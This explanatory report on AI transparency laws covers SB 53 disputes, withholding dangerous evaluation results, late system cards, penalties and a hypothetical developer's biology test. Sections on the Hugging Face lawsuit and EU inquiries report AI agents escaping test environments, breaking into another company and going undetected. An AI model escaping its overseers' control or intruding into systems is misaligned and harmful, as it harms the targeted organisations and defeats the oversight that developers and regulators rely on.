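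A lawsuit over training data may decide how far that reasoning extends. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires high-level summaries of the data used to train AI models. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI argues that the law compels its speech, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. A lower court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed.

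xAI's free-speech argument is the biggest threat to SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few disclosure laws would survive. The lower court used an intermediate test, and California wants a looser one. Transformer considers the trade-secret and vagueness arguments less of a threat to other AI laws, even if xAI wins on them.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not ruled by early December. A ruling for California would make SB 53 less vulnerable to legal challenge but would not decide whether a risk assessment is fact or opinion. A broad ruling for xAI would bind federal courts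 in California and encourage challenges in New York and Illinois, although courts there would not have to follow it.

### Results that are dangerous to publish

Courts can settle who has a right to information, but they are less helpful in deciding whether details about a virus are safe to publish. In its guidance for evaluators, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada presumes transparency but identifies three kinds of material to withhold: dangerous test data, insights from attacks on a model, and test questions that might end up in training data. Evaluators can still explain how they built and checked a dataset, and may be able to offer a made-up example.

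The guidance distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get more, and the developer may need every detail of a flaw to fix it. Evaluators also have to consider what readers could infer. If a report omits a prompt but describes the model's reply in detail, an attacker may be able to reconstruct the prompt.

It is unclear how many test questions to hold back to prevent contamination. Developers can use even a modest share of published questions to generate similar ones and train on those, so the Canadian guidance concludes that only withholding a large proportion substantially reduces the risk. Withholding so many questions makes the test harder for outsiders to criticise. Independent bodies could hold the private questions and run them on each new model.

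Developers have proposed three similar levels for biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would make the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations public. Detailed methods and complete descriptions of how an attack might unfold would go to trusted experts. Specific vulnerabilities would be disclosed only to those responsible for fixing them, until they are fixed or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

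The forum's members would benefit from some of these choices. The forum would keep training data private because of the risk of misuse and "proprietary concerns". A redaction log should separate these two kinds of reason. The forum also reserves detailed accounts of elicitation for trusted experts, though it acknowledges that many experts wanted them made public. STREAM, the reporting standard described earlier, asks developers to publish them. The forum suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation and the general approach, which is a reasonable compromise.

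Under the forum's proposal, how much should be published can also depend on the result. Some experts it consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model crosses a danger threshold, researchers might publish little more than the overall level of risk. This makes sense for technical detail, because evidence that a model can't do something is less useful to an attacker than evidence of how it can.

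A developer that publishes details only when they are reassuring will reveal a bad result by withholding them. If Halyard has described its last four biology tests in full and redacts the fifth, readers will guess that the fifth went badly. Halyard may as well publish that conclusion and withhold only the details. It could also decide before the test which details to withhold whatever the result, so that readers can't infer the result from the redactions.

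Technology can reduce how much developers and evaluators have to reveal to each other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways for outsiders to test proprietary systems. For example, a developer could load its model onto a secure chip, an evaluator could load its questions, and the chip could release only the score, so the developer would not see the questions and the evaluator could not copy the model. But the evaluator would still need to know that the developer had loaded the right model, and couldn't tell from the score alone why the model failed.

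Strict secrecy can also stop people from passing on warnings. Anthropic's confidentiality terms once barred organisations from sharing some information about cyber vulnerabilities, even with others they trusted. The company acted after Rep. Gottheimer objected, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. Confidentiality agreements for evaluators should let them warn the people who can fix an urgent danger.

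### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. The flaws do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

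The case for withholding the methods is strong. The harm is specific, would affect people all over the world, and can't be fixed quickly because organisations need time to replace their encryption. A summary was also enough for readers to act on, since a bank can move to the newer standards without knowing how an attack works. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

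Withholding the dates completely is harder to justify. Anthropic and OpenAI said they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without dates nobody outside the companies can check this. Exact dates might help a rival or a hostile government estimate how quickly it could make the same discovery. The companies could still show the dates to an independent body and publish its view on whether the reporting was prompt.

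The announcement also came late in a confusing week. On the Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the agency and other officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Rumours about other AI breakthroughs contributed, so the thin disclosure was not the only cause. Still, the authorities would have benefited from one agreed statement on the Wednesday that included the reassurance about the newer standards, which came on Saturday.

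Earlier that week, Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on encryption designed for the quantum era and published papers on it. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. Independent researchers couldn't assess the withheld weaknesses in the same way, but Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record. Such confirmation gives readers more than the developer's word without exposing the method.

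Anthropic had also openly described two attacks that affected no systems in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. These decisions each concerned an attack on cryptography, and the difference between them is easy to defend because it depends on who could get hurt.

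### One biological result in three versions

Suppose Halyard's in-house weapons test, which ended on 20 January 2027, compared two groups of 30 people with basic laboratory training. Each person planned how to produce a known biological agent, one group with the model and the other with a search engine. Expert graders passed 14 plans from the first group and 6 from the second, a difference of 27 percentage points. The approximate 95% margin of error is:

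1.96 × √(0.467 × 0.533 ÷ 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) ≈ 23 percentage points

Halyard publishes this in its system card on 1 March:

> **Public version.** The model helped people who had basic training to plan how to produce a known biological agent. With the model, 14 of 30 succeeded (47%), compared with 6 of 30 (20%) with a search engine, a difference of 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 50). The released model has extra safeguards because this difference exceeded the 15-point threshold we set before the test. Participants used a version without those safeguards. We withhold the agent's name, the grading guide and the scores for each stage because they could show an attacker where the model helps most. We also withhold the design of a planning tool that participants used, a trade secret on which we spent about 200 staff hours. We will review these redactions on 1 March 2028.

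The EU AI Office receives the result in Halyard's Model Report on the same day:

> This **regulator's version** names the agent and includes the grading guide, the planning tool's design and the scores for all five stages. Most of the difference came from stage 3, which 21 people completed with the model and 8 without it. The new safeguards blocked 196 of 200 test requests about that stage. We attach five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and our plan for the four requests that got through.

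The Illinois auditor doesn't start until 2028, and reads the file in a locked room at Halyard's office:

> **Auditor's version.** This file contains the unredacted system card, the redaction log and the records of our decision. We set the 15-point threshold on 11 December 2026. On 22 February the head of biosecurity recommended delaying the launch by two weeks to test the safeguards further. The chief executive rejected the recommendation on 24 February and recorded her reasons. One member of your team with biosecurity training may open the separate folder that contains the agent's name and the stage scores.

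The auditor's file shows whether Halyard followed its own framework, and the regulator's version shows how dangerous the model is. Both of these and the public version have to support the same conclusion. If the public version had described the difference as "modest", the redactions would have hidden the fact that its summary was misleading.

The disagreement over the launch date appears only in the auditor's file. Publishing it would neither reveal a trade secret nor endanger the public, so Halyard would have no good reason to redact it. But the state laws require only a summary, so Halyard can probably leave the disagreement out without disclosing the omission. STREAM recommends reporting any notable disagreement, and one sentence in the public version would be enough.

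Illinois officials would see less than the AI Office would. They would receive the redacted audit report, and might still not get the stage scores if they asked for more. Halyard could volunteer the scores, but it would then be harder to justify withholding them from California and New York.

Halyard must keep the information it redacted from the system card until at least 1 March 2032. The retention period for the Illinois audit report is longer, because the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. If Halyard withdraws the model on 1 September 2029, it must keep that copy until 1 September 2034.

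At the review on 1 March 2028, Halyard finds that two competitors have published planning tools much like its own. It releases the design and deletes "trade secret" from the log. It keeps the agent's name and the stage scores confidential because the safeguards still let some requests through and older copies of the plans would be as useful to an attacker as they were a year earlier.

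## Checking compliance and penalising late or missing reports

Anyone can check online whether Halyard's report came out on time and contained what it should, though outsiders can't read its redaction log. Journalists, small nonprofits and independent researchers have done much of this checking so far.

### How to check a release

The checker first needs the release date, which is the first day outsiders could use the model for their own work. The launch announcement is a good starting point, but the developer's change log or a customer's blog post may show that access began earlier.

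The next step is to find out when the report first appeared. The date printed on it is weak evidence, because a developer may post a report days after finishing it. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, is more reliable. Suppose a copy of Halyard's website from 27 February 2027 has no report and a copy from 3 March has one. If ten customers had started using the model on 8 February, the report was between 19 and 23 days late.

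The checker then compares the report with the law. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists the required contents. It takes longer to compare the report with the developer's own frontier AI framework, which SB 53 requires a large developer to follow. The checker should use the version of the framework in force on the release date and save a copy, because the developer may change it later.

A developer may have done work that its report leaves out. If Halyard promises in its framework to test for loss of control but its report doesn't mention such a test, Halyard may have skipped the test, or run it and left out the result. Either could break SB 53, but for different reasons, so it is worth asking the company which happened.

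### Late and missing cards in 2025

Before the state laws, checkers could only hold companies to their promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other developers agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations and adversarial testing results, on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised public transparency about their safety measures, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote both sets of promises in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Neither included a deadline, so the table counts the days from release to the first safety report.

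| Model | Released | First safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | At most 23 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No report |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. The model card that followed was six pages long, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google said the model was still a "preview", so a fuller technical report would come with the final version. It called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate".

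Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and noted that it lacked details such as red-teaming results. He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model was open to all its users. Outsiders could not tell which was true, and the difference matters because only the first would mean that people were using a model that Google had not finished testing.

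OpenAI said it published nothing on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. This fits the wording of the White House promise, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose risks it had assessed. Customers therefore could not know whether the improvement had brought GPT-4.1 closer to a danger threshold.

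Both excuses would be weaker under SB 53. Google was offering its preview to the public, including American college students, which would count as deployment. Because the law's test is computing power, a developer can't avoid reporting on a model by pointing to a better one in its own range.

### The "Pro" models and a correction

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, without a separate system card for either. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world at many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk.

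They noticed the problem by accident. While evaluating another model, they ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000. Pro did much better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did with tools. When they looked for OpenAI's safety results to compare with their own, they found none.

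A correction was added after readers pointed out an important mistake. A Pro "model" is probably the Thinking model with extra software that runs it several times and selects the best answer. Critics had also been complaining about missing Pro cards since o3-pro in 2025. OpenAI's reasoning, as one commenter explained it, seems to be that if the underlying model is safe to release even to people who will build malicious software around it, OpenAI's own software should not make it unsafe.

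That reasoning is sound only if the tests of the underlying model accounted for such software. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledged that running attempts in parallel can raise scores. It tested the Pro version on biology both for that reason and because the Thinking version was already near a danger threshold. Mahajan and the co-author could not find out whether the later Pro versions needed the same test. They thought GPT-5.4 Pro very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, mainly because of OpenAI's other safeguards. They still wanted a small outside team to test every major release that lacks a substantial card.

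The correction also weakens any legal complaint. SB 53 requires a report for a new or substantially modified *model*, and OpenAI could argue that Thinking and Pro are the same model. GPT-5.2 Pro also came out three weeks before the law took effect. OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion with a sentence in the Thinking card stating what Pro is and whether the safety results apply to it.

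### Grades and counts in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, and the other six got a D+ or lower.

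These grades are a poor guide to whether companies report on time, because the information-sharing grade combines ten indicators, including whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and how it lobbies on regulation. The index is more useful as evidence of broken promises. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger limits.

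The best recent count of late reports is still SemiAnalysis's study of Chinese developers. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for American developers since SB 53 took effect. Producing one would take fairly little work, because a handful of companies release nearly all the models the law covers.

### Complaints under SB 53

The first public accusation, which was not about lateness, came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in the first week of February 2026, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is dated 5 February. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "High" cybersecurity capability, so it treated the model as if it did.

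The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating meant OpenAI had to keep another promise. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a highly capable model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and the group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

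OpenAI admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had used the system card to clarify it. Being able to decide what a promise means on the day of a model's release gives a company a lot of freedom. OpenAI also lacked a definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and staff judgment. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Outsiders can interpret the framework's wording, but they need better tests or access to OpenAI's evidence to settle the question about autonomy.

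Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

The second complaint required much less technical judgment to assess. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. It said it would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations.

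OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices met the rules. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where Astra received the older framework's highest rating, but less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, publishing them would largely answer the complaint.

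By early December 2026 no SB 53 penalty had become public, against OpenAI or anyone else.

### The Hugging Face lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, but the state relied on older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance.

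The break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico. This is probably because a developer's loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily and has since asked California for a stronger law.

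The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. OpenAI later admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages.

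According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and worked constructively with the state. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

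The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by the two named defendants, the total would be small:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The figure could be far higher, because California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a misleading statement reached. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It has asked for a court order changing the company's practices, which could matter more to OpenAI than any fine.

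### The EU's first questions

In late August 2026, within a month of getting its new powers, the European AI Office sent formal requests for information to AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

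The requests come before any formal investigation. A company that ignores one, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents escaping from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission was still analysing the answers to its first requests. She said it could open investigations but announced no fines.

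Campaigners had urged the Commission to act faster. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. President Trump has put pressure on the EU in the other direction, accusing it of "robbing" American companies and threatening consequences after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

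### What a late report could cost

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York and Illinois also set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company that can count as a large developer, with revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

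For Halyard, which has $2 billion in revenue, it is 0.05%, or what the company takes in every four and a half hours.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Maximum for Halyard |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $60 million |
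| US clinical trial results | $10,000 a day after a formal notice and 30 days to comply, before inflation adjustments | $3.65 million for a year |

Halyard might gain more than $1 million by launching early. If it expects the new model to bring in $200 million in its first year, waiting two weeks for the report would postpone about $7.7 million of sales:

$200 million × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ $7.7 million

On a purely commercial calculation, Halyard would therefore do better to launch without the report, even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. Most companies would also consider the bad publicity, and a large customer might refuse to buy a model whose developer was breaking the law.

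The total penalty also depends on what counts as one violation, which SB 53 leaves open. OpenAI's missing risk tiers could count as three violations, one for each model, or twelve, one for each category in each model. The maximum penalty would be $3 million for three violations and $12 million for twelve. SB 53 sets no daily penalty, so a developer that is already late has little financial reason to hurry.

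Under American law, sponsors that fail to report clinical trial results on time can be fined $10,000 a day. The fine reaches $1 million on the hundredth day and keeps growing until the sponsor reports. But the FDA has hardly used this power. When DeVito and colleagues published their study in 2020, more than 12 years after Congress created the fines, the agency had not imposed any. Its October 2026 letters to Duchesnay and Addex are the formal step before a fine.

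A daily fine suits late reports because the harm grows for as long as people use the model without the results. But the fine has to start automatically, or nearly so. California could publish a dated list of covered releases with a link to each report, and start the daily fine a week after a report was due. Officials would then need to decide only whether a release counted as a deployment, and developers could contest that decision. A fine that depends on severity makes more sense for incomplete reports, since someone has to judge how important the missing information was.

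SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A smaller developer that fails to publish its basic transparency report therefore faces no fine under the act.

### False statements and good faith

A developer that publishes on time can still break the law if its report is false. SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following their own frameworks. "Materially" excludes trivial errors, such as a wrong page number.

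The exemption for honest mistakes applies only if the developer acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. Halyard's original figure of 6 successes, which it later corrected to 9, would probably qualify, because Halyard believed it and had a professional tester's count to support it. If an engineer had warned Halyard before publication that the logs were incomplete, the figure would be much harder to defend as reasonable, even if the chief executive believed it. Leaving the old figure online after learning of the error would be even harder to excuse.

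The exemption covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse a missing report or a failure to carry out a promised test, even if the mistake was honest. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, it might cover OpenAI's statements about its compliance if they were based on a sincere reading of an ambiguous framework. OpenAI could still be penalised for not applying the extra safeguards if a court decided that the framework had required them.

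California's unfair competition law, which the state is using against OpenAI, has no matching exemption. The state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving that the company meant to mislead anyone. The attorney general may therefore prefer this older law, even though its fine for each violation is smaller.

### Employees who report violations

Most false reports would be hard to spot without help from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting violations of the act or serious dangers to the public. These employees can report to the attorney general, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

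Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* explains that once an employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to an action such as a dismissal, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for that action. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, which matters because few people can afford to sue a company with $500 million in revenue.

These employees can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can sue over the missing or false report. The Midas Project can publish an accusation and hope the state acts. The definition also leaves out many people who might notice a problem. It probably doesn't cover a Halyard salesperson who learns that customers started using the model three weeks before the report came out, or Pell, an outside contractor.

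The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists three channels the EU has opened: a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate route for companies that build products on someone else's model. Those companies could be especially useful informants, because they test models on real work and may notice when the results don't match the developer's documents.

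### Does disclosure work without verification?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. ARI says enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the law "risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases". It also complains that a company can promise almost nothing in its framework, or drop a promise by publishing a new version.

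Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step". They argue that California should first gather evidence about AI's risks and how companies manage them, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave the public exposed. They disclose that one of the report's writers now works at Anthropic and an adviser now works at OpenAI. These ties are relevant, but they also call for California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government hears about serious incidents, which neither company would necessarily welcome.

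The record so far supports part of ARI's argument. If the Midas Project is right, outsiders have caught violations that were far from flagrant. The project found the missing risk tiers by comparing a long policy document with three system cards, and few customers would have noticed the omission. Outsiders can use public documents to find missing or contradictory information, however obscure, but the documents are much less useful for finding false information. Reading them could not have revealed whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy, or that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

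But detecting a violation does not guarantee a penalty. Evidence of the missing tiers has been public since September, with no known action under SB 53. An auditor might have confirmed the problem sooner, but the attorney general would still have had to decide whether to act. Similarly, the EU has stronger powers to demand information than California's public has, yet it still learned of some incidents from the news.

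Transparency has been a useful first step because it gave critics specific promises to check. Without OpenAI's published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the system cards with. The danger is that legislators will require nothing more. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had included outside audits in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. He left them out of SB 53 but predicted that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

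California has since moved in that direction without making audits compulsory. Under its September 2026 laws, a developer that chooses to be audited may reduce its legal liability for harm. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the governor's later order also raises the possibility of placing state-recognised verifiers inside frontier companies.

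Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in 2028, will be a better test of ARI's claim. The case for verification will be much stronger if auditors find serious breaches that journalists and nonprofits missed at the same companies. If they mostly find paragraphs missing from reports, California might benefit more from a public list of due dates and an official assigned to check it.
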